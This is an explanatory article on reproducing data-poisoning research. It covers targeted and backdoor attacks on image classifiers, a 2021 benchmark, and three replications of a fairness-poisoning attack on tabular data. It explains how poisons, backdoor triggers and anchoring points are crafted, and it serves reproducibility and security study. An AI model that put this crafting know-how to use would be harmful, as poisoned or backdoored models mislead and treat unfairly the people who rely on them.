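# How Unspecified Design Choices Change the Results of Re-implemented Poisoning Attacks

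## Poisoning attacks and what it means to re-implement one

Data poisoning is an attack on machine learning in which someone tampers with the data a model learns from, so that the trained model misbehaves. The threat grew as people began gathering training data from sources nobody checks closely, such as web pages, uploaded files and incoming e-mail. Researchers developed early attacks against support vector machines, a simple kind of classifier, around 2012, and began attacking deep neural networks a few years later. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which 28 organisations feared poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning.

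Poisoning attacks have different aims. An indiscriminate attack lowers a model's overall accuracy. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one chosen input without changing its other predictions. A backdoor attack makes the model respond to a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, while behaving normally on inputs without it.

Experiments on any of these attacks follow the same steps. The researcher starts with clean data, which in image research is very often CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, each 32 pixels square. The attacker then computes the poisoned examples, a step called crafting. A poison budget limits how many examples the attacker may alter or add, as a count or as a share of the training set. Image attacks usually also have a perturbation bound, the largest change allowed to any pixel, given as a fraction of 255 because pixel values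 run from 0 to 255. The researcher puts the poisoned examples into the training set, trains the victim (the model together with its training procedure) on the result, and measures the damage.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which has two meanings. For a targeted attack, it is the share of trials in which the model gives the chosen input the wrong label the attacker wanted. For backdoors, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry define it in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) as the fraction of test images from outside the attacker's class that the model assigns to that class once the trigger is added. Indiscriminate attacks need other measures, and these can disagree. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) poisoned a spam dataset with budgets from 5% to 20%. Most of the loss in test accuracy had already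 occurred at 5%, but the quantity the attacker was maximising kept rising, from about 908 to 998.

### The victim's training inside the attacker's problem

Researchers write the whole chain as one optimisation problem with two levels. At the outer level the attacker picks the poisoned data. At the inner level the victim fits a model to whatever data arrives:

$$\max_{D_p}\; L_{\text{attack}}(\hat\theta)\quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{train}}(\theta;\,D_c\cup D_p)$$

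Here $D_c$ is the clean data, $D_p$ is the poisoned data, and $\hat\theta$ is the victim's final parameters. $L_{\text{train}}$ is the loss, or measure of error, that the victim minimises, and $L_{\text{attack}}$ is the loss the attacker wants to raise. If $L_{\text{attack}}$ covers ordinary test data, the attack is indiscriminate. If it covers only selected inputs, the same formula describes a targeted attack, as *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) sets out. For targeted attacks, many writers instead have the attacker minimise the loss of the chosen input under the wrong label, which gives the min-min form in the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025).

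The attacker never touches $\hat\theta$ directly, and this is why the victim's settings matter so much. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, assume an attacker who knows the victim's training procedure. Apart from a filter for suspicious points, their victim minimises

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2+\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

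The first term is regularisation, a penalty on large parameters whose strength $\lambda$ the victim chooses; the second is the average loss over the training set. To improve a poisoned point $\tilde x$, the attacker must know how the attack loss changes as the point moves. The point acts on that loss only through $\hat\theta$, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{attack}}}{\partial \tilde x}=-\,g^{\top}H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 \ell(\hat\theta;\tilde x,\tilde y)}{\partial\hat\theta\,\partial\tilde x}$$

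where $g$ is the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the parameters, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the victim's training loss. That matrix contains the term $\lambda I$. The victim's regularisation therefore stands inside the attacker's own formula, and a different $\lambda$ calls for different poisons.

Such a setting is easy to carry over wrongly. Costa and colleagues also place the penalty only in the victim's problem, but they write it as $\lambda\|\beta\|^2$, without the factor of 1/2, and they sum the loss over the training points, whereas Koh and colleagues average it. On a training set of 400 points, Costa and colleagues' $\lambda=1$ corresponds to $2/400=0.005$ in Koh and colleagues' notation. A replicator who copied the 1 unchanged would make the penalty 200 times too strong.

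Logistic regression with this penalty has a single best solution, so any sound solver finds the same model. Deep networks have no such guarantee, so the trained model depends on the optimiser (the rule for updating the parameters), the learning rate (the size of each update), the number of epochs (passes through the data) and the seed (the number that fixes the program's random draws). For a deep network, the "arg min" is better read as "whatever this training run returns". Every setting of the run is then part of the definition of $\hat\theta$, and so of the attacker's score.

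*MetaPoison* (2020) explains that the two-level problem is also intractable for deep networks, because an exact method would have to retrain the victim after each adjustment to the poisons. Shortcuts that leave the victim's training out of the crafting formula therefore dominated the field at that time. The victim must still be trained before anyone can count successes, so its training settings still affect the results.

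### Four attacks on image classifiers

Four of these shortcuts recur in the evidence on replication. All are meant to be clean-label attacks, meaning that a person looking at a poisoned image should find its label correct. Most work with features, the numbers a network computes from an image before its final layer uses them to predict a class.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) introduced feature collision in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. The attacker takes a base image $b$ from the class that the victim should wrongly predict, and changes its pixels until its features match those of the target image $t$:

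$$p=\arg\min_x\;\|f(x)-f(t)\|^2+\beta\|x-b\|^2$$

The function $f$ returns the features, and the second term keeps the poison looking like $b$. The victim's model learns to put the poison in the base class, and it tends to classify the target the same way because the two are close in feature space. When the victim retrained only the last layer of a network to tell dogs from fish, the attack succeeded with one poison in all 1,099 trials. That task had more adjustable weights than training images, so the model was bound to fit the poison. When every layer could change, the attack needed about 50 poisons, each blended with a copy of the target at 30% opacity.

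The convex polytope attack from *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) only requires the poisons to surround the target in feature space, not to coincide with it, so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs. Any linear final layer that puts all the poisons in one class then puts the target in that class too. The guarantee fails if the victim does not fit the poisons, so Zhu and colleagues chose training settings under which their victim would overfit its 500 images.

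Turner and colleagues introduced the clean-label backdoor. A standard backdoor attack stamps a patch on random images and relabels them, and the wrong labels reveal the attack. Stamping only images that already belong to the attacker's class avoids this but hardly works, because the model can recognise those images without the patch. Even with a quarter of a class poisoned, the attack passed 50% success for only one of the ten classes. The clean-label attacker therefore first distorts each image slightly, in the direction that most raises the error of a separately trained model, and then adds the patch. The distortion makes the image hard to classify, so the victim model learns to rely on the patch.

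Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, keep the patch out of the training data. The attacker pastes it on images of a source class, then alters images of the class to be predicted until their features match those of the patched images. Only the altered images go into the training set, and the patch first appears at test time. The word "target" can confuse anyone coding from several of these papers, because Saha and colleagues use "target category" for the class that the victim should wrongly predict, while Shafahi and colleagues use "target instance" for the image it should get wrong.

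### Rerunning, re-implementing and testing in a new setup

People use "reproduce" for at least three activities. One is rerunning the original code, which shows whether it yields the published figure. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues make this fairly easy for their benchmark by supplying code, trained networks, files that fix the setup of each trial, and a script that scores 100 batches of poisons. Researchers who want a place on the leaderboard must also post their poisoned images, so that others can check a score without crafting poisons themselves. A rerun leaves few choices open, but it repeats any bug in the code. It can also be unclear which number to match. On TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 image classes, the project's web page lists a 32% success rate for feature collision against networks the attacker has not seen, while the paper lists 2%.

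Re-implementing an attack means writing new code from the paper's description, with or without looking at the original code. This tests whether the description is sufficient and whether another programmer who follows it gets the same result. Three teams did this for one attack on the fairness of classifiers. The replicator has to make the unspecified choices, which are the decisions that the experiment needs and the paper does not settle. A choices table lists each one with the option taken, the reason for it and the results of the alternatives.

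Some gaps are misprints. In their appendix, Schwarzschild and colleagues give a learning rate for feature collision as 0.001 × 0.5⁶ = 0.00015625, but the product is 0.000015625. A replicator who uses the printed decimal trains the victim at ten times the learning rate of one who does the multiplication. The smaller value is much closer to the 0.0000185 that Shafahi and colleagues used.

Testing the claim in a new setup means keeping the idea of the attack but changing the data, the model or the attacker's knowledge. Turner and colleagues' appendix on "reproducing" the original 2017 backdoor attack is an example. In the original setting, the attacker trained the model, and the number of poisons needed received little study. Turner and colleagues moved the attack to CIFAR-10 and a standard network, and found that about 75 poisoned images were enough. This result is useful, but it is weak evidence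 of whether the 2017 figures were right. Similarly, a failure in a new setup narrows the original claim without showing that anyone made a mistake.

### The 2021 benchmark and its baselines

In the best-known attempt to rebuild several attacks side by side, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021) re-created an original test of each of the four attacks within one framework. They stayed close to the papers but replaced the sampling. The original experiments were small. The feature collision and convex polytope papers used 30 and 50 trials per experiment, always on the same trained models, and the hidden-trigger paper showed ten class pairs on CIFAR-10. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials for each attack, each time drawing one of ten trained copies of the network, then a random target image, base class and set of base images. They then changed one component at a time and compared each variation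 with this baseline.

| Attack | Rebuilt baseline on CIFAR-10 | Success rate ± one standard error | Nearest figure in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 50 poisons; all layers of a small AlexNet retrained | 92% ± 2.71 | about 60% for birds taken as dogs; 53% for random airplanes |
| Convex polytope | 5 poisons; last layer of a ResNet-18 retrained | 88% ± 3.25 | near or above 50% for most victims |
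| Clean-label backdoor | 500 poisons; narrow ResNet trained from scratch | 86% ± 3.47 | above 50% for half the classes with 75 poisons |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 800 poisons; last layer of a modified AlexNet retrained | 69% ± 4.62 | accuracy on patched images down from 99.3% to 18.2% in a two-class task |

(AlexNet and ResNet are families of image networks; ResNet is the more modern.)

The error figures come from the formula $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$ with $N=100$, which treats each trial as a single success or failure. A 95% interval is about twice as wide, so the top three rates are too close to rank, and only the hidden-trigger attack is clearly weaker. Its 69% rate is also uncertain, because the appendix lists another hidden-trigger result, 51%, as 8 points below the baseline, which implies a baseline of 59%. The text gives the baseline's perturbation bound as 16/255 in the main part and 8/255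 in the appendix, and 59% is the rate reported for a run at 8/255.

The rebuilt experiments differ from the originals, so differences between the last two columns don't imply an error on either side. Zhu and colleagues crafted their poisons against as many as 18 networks at once and tested them on victims with other parameters or another architecture. The 2021 baseline crafts poisons on the same network that the victim then retrains, which is an easier task. It also takes the retraining images from the data the network was first trained on. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that the original experiments did this too, but Zhu and colleagues kept the two sets separate.

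For the hidden trigger attack, the original CIFAR-10 figure is the accuracy of a two-class model, whereas the rebuilt victim model has ten classes. Saha and colleagues report a success rate of 69.3%, but for a 20-class task on another dataset, so its agreement with the 69% from the re-implementation is a coincidence.

The clean-label backdoor shows that a re-implementation can match the original schedule in epochs and still make far fewer updates. Turner and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 50 images and lowered the learning rate after steps 40,000 and 60,000. On 50,000 images, that is 100 epochs with drops after epochs 40 and 60. The 2021 re-implementation uses the same epoch schedule but with batches of 128 images throughout, so it makes about 39,000 updates instead of 100,000.

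To show how little the original papers had in common, Schwarzschild and colleagues tabulated their designs, with a "yes" wherever a feature appeared in any of a paper's experiments:

| | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data normalisation | no | yes | no | yes |
| Data augmentation | no | no | yes | no |
| Optimiser SGD | no | no | yes | yes |
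| Only the last layer retrained | yes | yes | no | yes |
| All layers retrained | yes | yes | no | no |
| Training from scratch | no | no | yes | no |
| White-box attacker | yes | no | no | yes |
| Grey-box attacker | no | yes | no | no |
| Black-box attacker | no | yes | yes | no |
| Crafting on several networks | no | yes | no | no |
| Smallest perturbation bound on CIFAR-10 | none | 25.5/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |

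Normalisation rescales pixel values to a common range, and augmentation means training on randomly shifted or mirrored copies of the images. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard optimiser for image networks; the papers that did not use it used another optimiser, Adam. A white-box attacker has the victim's network, a grey-box attacker knows its architecture but not its parameters, and a black-box attacker knows neither.

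No row of the table has the same entry for all four attacks, so readers could not tell from the published success rates which attack was strongest. The table is no substitute for the papers, because it lists the clean-label backdoor as not using normalisation, while Turner and colleagues include per-image standardisation, a form of normalisation, in their augmentation.

Changing one component at a time shows which change caused a drop, and some single changes cause drops of more than 80 percentage points. But this design cannot show how two changes combine, and a replicator's setup usually differs from the original in several places at once.

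These results date from 2021 and come from small images and networks that were not new even then. They remain a common starting point, and later work has built on the benchmark's code. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, took gradient matching, a newer targeted attack also known as Witches' Brew, from that code. They ran it on 100 airplane pictures from CIFAR-10 against each of the nine wrong classes, with eight trials per combination of picture and class. The average success rate was 78.94%, but the attack succeeded every time for 58.67% of the combinations and in fewer than 40% of trials for 17.44% of them. In the 2021 benchmark, the same attack had reached 45% against the same architecture, ResNet-18, with the same poison budget of 1%. The benchmark trained its victim networks for 200 epochs and drew its targets at random,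 while the 2025 study trained for 40 epochs and targeted only airplanes. Either difference could explain part of the gap.

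## Finding what a paper leaves open: three replications of one fairness attack

Replicators have to notice an unspecified choice before they can test it, and most gaps are easy to miss. *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) presents poisoning attacks that make a classifier treat two groups of people more unequally. Three teams tried to replicate the paper for the 2021 ML Reproducibility Challenge, which encourages people to check published results.

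The three replications reached different verdicts. Tafuro, Lombardo and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, supported three of the five main claims. Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues (2022), in a report with the same title, confirmed most of the claims they tested. Kirca, Hamerslag and colleagues (2022), in *[¬Re] Reproducibility Study of ’Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks’*, reported that their replication failed.

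### How the attacks work

The experiments use three tabular datasets about people. German Credit has 20 attributes for each person, and the classifier predicts good or bad credit. COMPAS covers defendants from Broward County, Florida, and the classifier predicts who will reoffend within two years. For Drug Consumption, the classifier predicts whether someone has ever taken cocaine. Gender is the sensitive attribute in all three, and it divides people into an advantaged group $a$ and a disadvantaged group $d$.

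Mehrabi and colleagues measure unfairness in two ways. Statistical parity difference compares how often the two groups receive the positive prediction:

$$\text{SPD}=\left|P(\hat Y=+1\mid a)-P(\hat Y=+1\mid d)\right|$$

Equality of opportunity difference makes the same comparison, but only among people whose true label $Y$ is positive:

$$\text{EOD}=\left|P(\hat Y=+1\mid a,\,Y=+1)-P(\hat Y=+1\mid d,\,Y=+1)\right|$$

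If the model gives a positive prediction to 60% of men and 45% of women, the SPD is 0.15. The attacker wants both numbers to rise.

The influence attack on fairness is an adaptation of the attack by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, and uses their formula for moving a poisoned point. It has seven steps:

1. Draw one advantaged person at random as the positive poison, and one disadvantaged person as the negative poison.
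2. Copy these two points until the number of poisons is $\epsilon$ times the number of clean training points.
3. Run an anomaly detector on all the data. The points it would accept form the feasible set.
4. Train the victim on the clean and poisoned data together.
5. Move each of the two poisons by a step of size $\eta$ in the direction that raises the attack loss.
6. If a poison has left the feasible set, replace it with the nearest point inside.
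7. Update all the copies, recompute the feasible set and go back to step 4.

The number of copies depends on the class sizes. The attacker adds $\epsilon$ times as many positive poisons as there are clean negative points, and $\epsilon$ times as many negative poisons as there are clean positive points. Suppose the training set has 560 positive and 240 negative points. At $\epsilon=0.1$ the attacker adds 24 positive and 56 negative poisons, which make up about 9% of the enlarged set, not 10%. At $\epsilon=1$ the poisons are half of the data, and the two classes are the same size.

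The attack loss adds an accuracy term and a fairness term:

$$L_{\text{adv}}=\ell_{\text{acc}}+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i d_i\,(z_i-\bar z)$$

The accuracy term is the hinge loss, the usual loss for a support vector machine. The fairness term sums over the $N$ people in the test set, where $z_i$ is a number that encodes person $i$'s group, $\bar z$ is the average of these numbers, and $d_i$ is the person's signed distance from the model's decision boundary. The sum is large when one group lies mostly on the positive side of the boundary and the other on the negative side. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to the fairness term. In Koh and colleagues' paper, $\lambda$ instead denotes the strength of the victim's regularisation.

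The anchoring attacks place poisons near chosen targets, without using gradients. The attacker picks a target with a negative label from the advantaged group and places positive poisons from the same group within distance $\tau$ of the target. The attacker also picks a target with a positive label from the disadvantaged group and places negative poisons from that group around it. The poisons contradict the labels of the targets and of people like them, so the decision boundary shifts in favour of the advantaged group.

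In random anchoring, the attacker picks both targets at random. In non-random anchoring, the attacker counts how many people with the same group and label lie within a radius $\sigma$ of each candidate, and picks the candidate with the highest count. The aim is to affect as many similar people as possible.

Mehrabi and colleagues found that the influence attack on fairness was the most damaging of the attacks they compared. Koh and colleagues' original influence attack greatly lowered accuracy but had little effect on fairness. The anchoring attacks harmed accuracy less, and in most cases increased unfairness more than a rival fairness attack that Mehrabi and colleagues rebuilt for the comparison. The results appear only in graphs, so a replicator has to estimate the target numbers by eye.

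### Taking inventory

The two algorithm boxes are a good place to look for gaps, because every symbol in them needs a value before a program can run. A replicator can go through them line by line, looking for each symbol's value, the seed and number of repeats for each random draw, and the condition that ends each loop. Mehrabi and colleagues also released code, with a README that gives one command per attack for the German Credit dataset. The table compares the paper with those commands.

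| Decision | Paper | README | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data split | 80% training, 20% test | – | seed; whether both parts have the same mix of groups |
| Repetitions | – | – | number of runs; how to combine them |
| Poison fraction $\epsilon$ | values including 0.1 and 1 | 0.1 | – |
| Accuracy term | hinge loss | – | sum or average over people |
| Fairness weight $\lambda$ | 1 | – | how to encode the groups; scale of the distance |
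| Victim's regularisation | – | – | whether there is any, and its strength |
| Step size $\eta$ | an input without a value | – | the value |
| Distance $\tau$ | 0 | – | effect of the detector on it |
| Radius $\sigma$ | a symbol without a value | – | the value; how to break ties |
| Anomaly detector | a function $B$ | slab filter | threshold; detector for the other datasets |
| End of the loop | "for t = 1, 2, ..." | 10,000 gradient iterations | which pass supplies the final poisons |
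| Columns of German Credit | all 20 attributes | gender column has index 36 | how to turn categories into numbers |

The README partly fills some gaps, but it also points to one that isn't apparent from the paper. It refers to a column with index 36, which a table with 20 columns can't have, so the code must split some attributes into several columns, probably one for each category. The README's commands cover only one dataset at one poison fraction, and they may be examples rather than the settings used for the published graphs. None of them sets a seed, a step size or $\sigma$, so a replicator has to look for these in the code.

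### Gaps behind the settled values

Some of the values stated in the paper are still ambiguous. The effect of the fairness weight $\lambda=1$ depends on the relative scale of the two terms. Mehrabi and colleagues divide the fairness term by $N$ but don't say whether the accuracy term is a sum or an average. With 200 test points, summing the hinge loss instead of averaging it makes the accuracy term 200 times larger, which has the same effect as setting $\lambda$ to 0.005. In their experiments, the attack at low $\lambda$ behaves like the original influence attack, which hardly affects fairness. A replicator who summed the loss would therefore see a weak fairness attack and might blame the paper.

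The group encoding also affects the attack. Writing the groups as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1 doubles the fairness term. Swapping 0 and 1 changes the sign of each $z_i-\bar z$, so the attack pushes the model in the opposite direction.

The paper doesn't state which gender counts as advantaged in each dataset, although it mentions men in hiring as an example. If an attack moves each rate by 10 points in men's favour, the model that favours 60% of men and 45% of women will favour 70% and 35%, and the SPD rises from 0.15 to 0.35. If the groups are swapped, the same attack gives 50% and 55%, and the SPD falls to 0.05. The attack would then seem to have made the model fairer, because the SPD is an absolute value and doesn't show that the bias has changed direction.

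The choice of positive label affects the EOD but not the SPD, because two groups that differ by 15 points in positive predictions also differ by 15 points in negative ones. In COMPAS, the EOD compares men and women who reoffended if "+1" means "will reoffend", and those who did not if it means "will not reoffend". Mehrabi and colleagues describe the prediction task for each dataset but don't give the sign of the labels. A replicator who matches the SPD curves but not the EOD curves should check the sign first.

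#### The detector can undo τ = 0

With $\tau=0$, each anchoring poison starts as an exact copy of its target with the opposite label. The attacker then has to move it into the feasible set, and how far it moves depends on the detector. Nalmpantis and colleagues describe two detectors on their poster. The L2 filter removes points that lie too far from the centre of their class. The slab filter first projects the points onto the line between the two class centres, and then measures the distance along that line. With $\mu_y$ for the centre of class $y$, the two filters accept a point when

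$$\|x-\mu_y\|\le r_y \qquad\text{or}\qquad \left|(x-\mu_y)^{\top}(\mu_+-\mu_-)\right|\le s_y$$

An anchoring poison takes its features from one class and its label from the other, so it tends to lie far from the centre of its labelled class. A strict threshold moves it away from the target, while a loose one leaves it in place. Two replicators who both set $\tau=0$ but choose different thresholds can therefore train their victims on different poisons.

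Mehrabi and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether the victim uses the detector. In the text, the feasible set contains the data the defender considers clean enough to train on, but in the algorithm, the victim trains on all the clean and poisoned data. The poisons would pass the filter anyway, because the attacker has moved them into the feasible set. However, filtering would remove unusual clean points, so the victim might start from a different level of unfairness.

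#### Step size and regularisation act together

The choice of hinge loss creates a difficulty that only appears when someone works out the update. For a linear model, the hinge loss of a point is $\max(0,\,1-y\,\theta^{\top}x)$. Its second derivative with respect to $\theta$ is zero wherever it exists, so the data contribute nothing to the matrix $H$ in the influence formula. If the victim has a regularisation term $\frac{c}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, then $H=cI$, and apart from constant factors step 5 becomes

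$$\tilde x\;\leftarrow\;\tilde x+\frac{\eta\,\tilde y}{c}\,g$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the model's parameters. This holds for a poison with $\tilde y\,\theta^{\top}\tilde x<1$. A poison beyond that margin has a derivative of zero and doesn't move at all.

The update divides by zero without regularisation, so the code must include some, but the paper gives no value for it. For a given model, halving the regularisation strength $c$ lengthens the step as much as doubling the step size $\eta$. Copying $\eta$ from someone else's code therefore doesn't reproduce the same step if the regularisation differs.

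#### Neighbours, identity numbers and gender

The radius $\sigma$ determines which person the non-random attack targets. If it is very small, nobody has any neighbours and all candidates tie at zero. If it is very large, everyone with the same group and label is a neighbour, so the candidates tie again. In both cases the program's tie-breaking rule picks the target, often the first row of the table. A replicator can print the neighbour counts for several radii to see where the choice of target is stable.

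In Drug Consumption, the distances may mean very little. The features Mehrabi and colleagues used for this dataset include "ID", an identity number that shouldn't help predict cocaine use but can dominate the distances. If the other features have values near zero and nobody rescales the columns, two people with identical answers and identity numbers 50 apart are 50 units apart. With a radius of 1, each person's only possible neighbours would be those with adjacent numbers. The detectors also measure distances, so the column would distort the feasible set. Dropping it is sensible but departs from the paper, so a careful replicator runs the attack with and without it.

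Gender is also among the prediction features for COMPAS and Drug Consumption. The influence attack moves a poison's features in small steps. The algorithm has no step that keeps the gender column fixed or rounds it to a valid value, so after a few passes a poison could have a gender value of 0.7. The replicator can freeze the column, round it or allow such values, and each option gives the attacker a different amount of freedom.

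#### Two random draws and one test set

The influence attack builds all its poisons from two randomly drawn people. At $\epsilon=1$ the attacker may add hundreds of poisons, but only two are distinct. A different seed replaces both starting points, and so every poison in the training set. The paper doesn't report the number of runs, so a point on one of its curves could be an average or the result of a single run. A replicator who runs the attack once with another seed can get a result above or below the curve without having made an error.

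Mehrabi and colleagues calculate the attack loss on the test set and describe only a training set and a test set. Their fairness scores therefore seem to come from the same people whose predictions the attacker was optimising against. Measuring fairness on a separate third group would probably show a weaker attack. This would also be closer to a real attack, since an attacker rarely has data on the exact people the model will be used on. In both versions, a small test set adds sampling error to the scores.

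### When the loop ends

Tafuro and colleagues tested one of these gaps by implementing a different stopping method as an extension of their replication, and the effectiveness of the attacks changed. This is the clearest evidence from the three replications that a choice the paper leaves open can change its results.

The influence attack moves the poisoned points on every pass, so a run of 100 passes gives the victim model different training data than a run of 10,000. A replicator could reasonably stop after a fixed number of passes, stop when the attack loss no longer rises, or run for a long time and keep the poisoned points from the best pass.

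The last rule needs a definition of "best", and the attack loss and the fairness measures can rank passes differently. The fairness term in the loss grows whenever an advantaged person moves further onto the positive side of the boundary, while the SPD changes only when someone crosses it. The attack loss can therefore keep rising after the SPD has stopped, much as Costa and colleagues saw their attacker's objective rise after most of the damage to accuracy was done. The loss also has an accuracy term, so a pass can score well by causing errors that fall equally on both groups.

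With random anchoring, however, each pass of the loop as printed draws new targets and replaces the previous poisons, so later passes are no better on average than earlier ones. If the program returns the last pass, the number of passes only changes which random draw it returns, but if it returns the best pass, the number matters a great deal. Suppose one draw in 20 gives an SPD above some high value. The best of 10 draws exceeds that value about 40% of the time, and the best of 100 more than 99% of the time. A replicator who used a single draw would then find a much weaker attack than one who kept the best of 100, even if the rest of their code were identical.

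Non-random anchoring should not depend on the stopping rule, because the target is the same on every pass and, with $\tau=0$, so are the poisons. Replicators can therefore test their code by varying the number of passes. If the result changes, the program is doing something that the printed algorithm does not include. The test is worth running because the commands in the authors' README specify 10,000 gradient iterations even for the anchoring attacks, which use no gradients.

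Replicators don't have to choose a stopping rule in advance. If the program saves the attack loss, SPD, EOD and test error after every pass, they can use one long run to find the result under each rule. They can also check whether the run ever reaches the published value. If it does, the stopping rule could explain the discrepancy. Otherwise, the cause is probably elsewhere.

### What the three teams did

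Tafuro and colleagues stayed closest to the original code. They found that they could not reproduce the results from the paper alone, and that doing so was difficult even with the code. They rewrote parts of the program and made what they call "numerous assumptions". In their slides, they mention missing parts in the existing code and describe the victim as a support vector machine with L2 regularisation, the squared parameter penalty that the influence update needs. They abbreviate its loss as "SH", which probably stands for a smoothed hinge. Smoothing would give the loss a second derivative near the margin, so the data would contribute to $H$ after all.

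Nalmpantis and colleagues wrote and released their own implementation, which they describe as better structured and easier to extend. They set out to verify three claims: that the attacks harm fairness and outperform existing attacks, that anchoring harms fairness while hardly affecting performance, and that the influence attack offers a controllable trade-off between harming performance and harming fairness. They confirmed most of the claims and published errata and explanations for the rest. The conclusions on their poster support the first and third claims but leave out the claim that anchoring hardly affects performance, which may be the one that needed explaining.

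The poster also shows two differences from the printed method. Nalmpantis and colleagues use binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for logistic regression, for the accuracy term of the attack loss, where Mehrabi and colleagues use the hinge loss. The hinge loss ignores people the model classifies correctly by a sufficient margin, while cross-entropy still counts them a little, so the balance between accuracy and fairness at $\lambda=1$ is different. Nalmpantis and colleagues also train the model on the filtered data, which follows Mehrabi and colleagues' text rather than their algorithm. Most of the claims still held, which suggests that the general pattern doesn't depend on the exact loss, but this is weaker evidence about the height of any particular curve.

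In their extension, Nalmpantis and colleagues reversed the sign of $\lambda$ so that the attack counteracted the bias in the data, and proposed this as a way to make a dataset fairer. As $\lambda$ varies, the bias passes through zero, where the two groups receive equal treatment on the chosen measure. Swapping the encoding of the groups also reverses the sign of the fairness term, so a programmer who encodes the groups the wrong way round will accidentally build this debiasing method while trying to replicate an attack.

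Kirca and colleagues' report has the label [¬Re], which comes from ReScience C, a journal for replications of computational research. "Re" stands for replication, "Rp" for reproduction, and the logical sign ¬ for failure. The journal's editors define a reproduction as a rerun of the original computation. In a replication, researchers follow the published method but vary the technical details, to "change something that everyone believes shouldn't matter". [¬Re] therefore means that a new attempt at the study did not give the original results, whereas [¬Rp] would mean that the original code did not produce the published graphs.

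ReScience C expects replicators who report a failure to document it and to have tried to contact the original authors. The editors also contact those authors and invite readers to look for errors in the new code. They declare the original research non-replicable only if nobody finds any. However, the bibliographic records of Kirca and colleagues and Nalmpantis and colleagues link to reviews on OpenReview, a separate reviewing site, and not to the journal's usual public reviews on GitHub. Kirca and colleagues' label may thus rest on the judgement of the team and its reviewers, without the longer search for errors.

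The journal published the failed replication and Nalmpantis and colleagues' successful one in the same issue, in May 2022. The labels make the contrast look sharper than it has to be. Tafuro and colleagues found the paper insufficient and supported only three of its five claims, yet their title has the label [Re]. Another team with the same results could reasonably have chosen [¬Re]. The numbers of supported claims are also hard to compare, because Tafuro and colleagues divided the paper into five claims and Nalmpantis and colleagues divided it into three. Tafuro and colleagues could count one failed comparison as a failed claim, while Nalmpantis and colleagues might include it in a broader claim that mostly held.

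Two of the teams may also have been connected. Nalmpantis and colleagues thank the organiser of the FACT master's course at the University of Amsterdam, and Kirca and colleagues' code repository is also named FACT. If both teams took the course, they may have had the same teachers and advice, and any agreement between them would be slightly weaker evidence.

### Tracing a difference to a choice

Among the differences between these studies, only the stopping method has a demonstrated effect, because Tafuro and colleagues changed it on purpose and compared the results. The cross-entropy loss and the filtered training data are plausible causes of smaller discrepancies, but they came with a complete rewrite, and any line of the new program could have contributed. It is similarly hard to isolate why Kirca and colleagues failed and Nalmpantis and colleagues succeeded, since two separate programs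 can differ in every row of the inventory.

ReScience C recommends checking that a study is reproducible before trying to replicate it, because otherwise nobody can trace a difference in results back to the code or the data. For the fairness attacks, that means first running the original program unchanged, with the old library versions listed in the README, such as Python 3.6 and a TensorFlow release no later than 1.12.3. If this reproduces the published curves, the replicator can change one choice at a time in that program, such as the seed, the detector's threshold, the ID column or the stopping rule. If it doesn't, no re-implementation could be expected to match the curves, and a [¬Re] verdict would reflect something missing from the public record.

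Whether a claim holds under new design choices also depends on the kind of claim. *Reassessing Fairness*, a 2025 paper, replicated a different fairness attack, published in 2024, on graph neural networks, which learn from items and the links between them. The attacker poisons the data by adding new items to the graph. The replication confirmed that the attack reduces fairness while the models remain useful, but it only partly supported the claim that the attack outperforms others. A claim that fairness gets worse can hold under many combinations of settings, but a comparison between two attacks depends on the unspecified choices in both, and a setting that weakens only one of them can reverse the ranking. When time is short, it makes sense to start by testing how the unspecified choices affect comparisons with other attacks.

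## Choosing the data: splits, preprocessing, targets and dataset size

After listing the details a paper leaves out, a replicator has to start with the data, because every later step depends on them. The data also limit how closely anyone can match a published number, since a small test set gives an uncertain score however good the code is.

### Records, features and encoding

One dataset name can refer to several versions. German Credit, which the fairness attack uses, describes 1,000 loans from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) points out that the data include only applicants the bank had approved. The sample also deliberately and heavily overrepresents bad loans, so its 700 good and 300 bad loans don't reflect the bank's real default rate.

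The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* page describes two files. One has the original categories. The other is a numeric version that Strathclyde University edited, with some ordered categories coded as integers and several indicator variables added. Mehrabi and colleagues do not specify the encoding for the fairness attack.

The encoding of categorical attributes matters because the anomaly detector and the non-random anchoring attack both depend on distances. If each category has its own column of zeros and ones, two people in different categories are always √2 apart on that attribute, whereas if the categories are numbered from 1 to 5, they can be anywhere from 1 to 4 apart. The encoding can therefore change which person has the most neighbours, and so which person the attacker targets.

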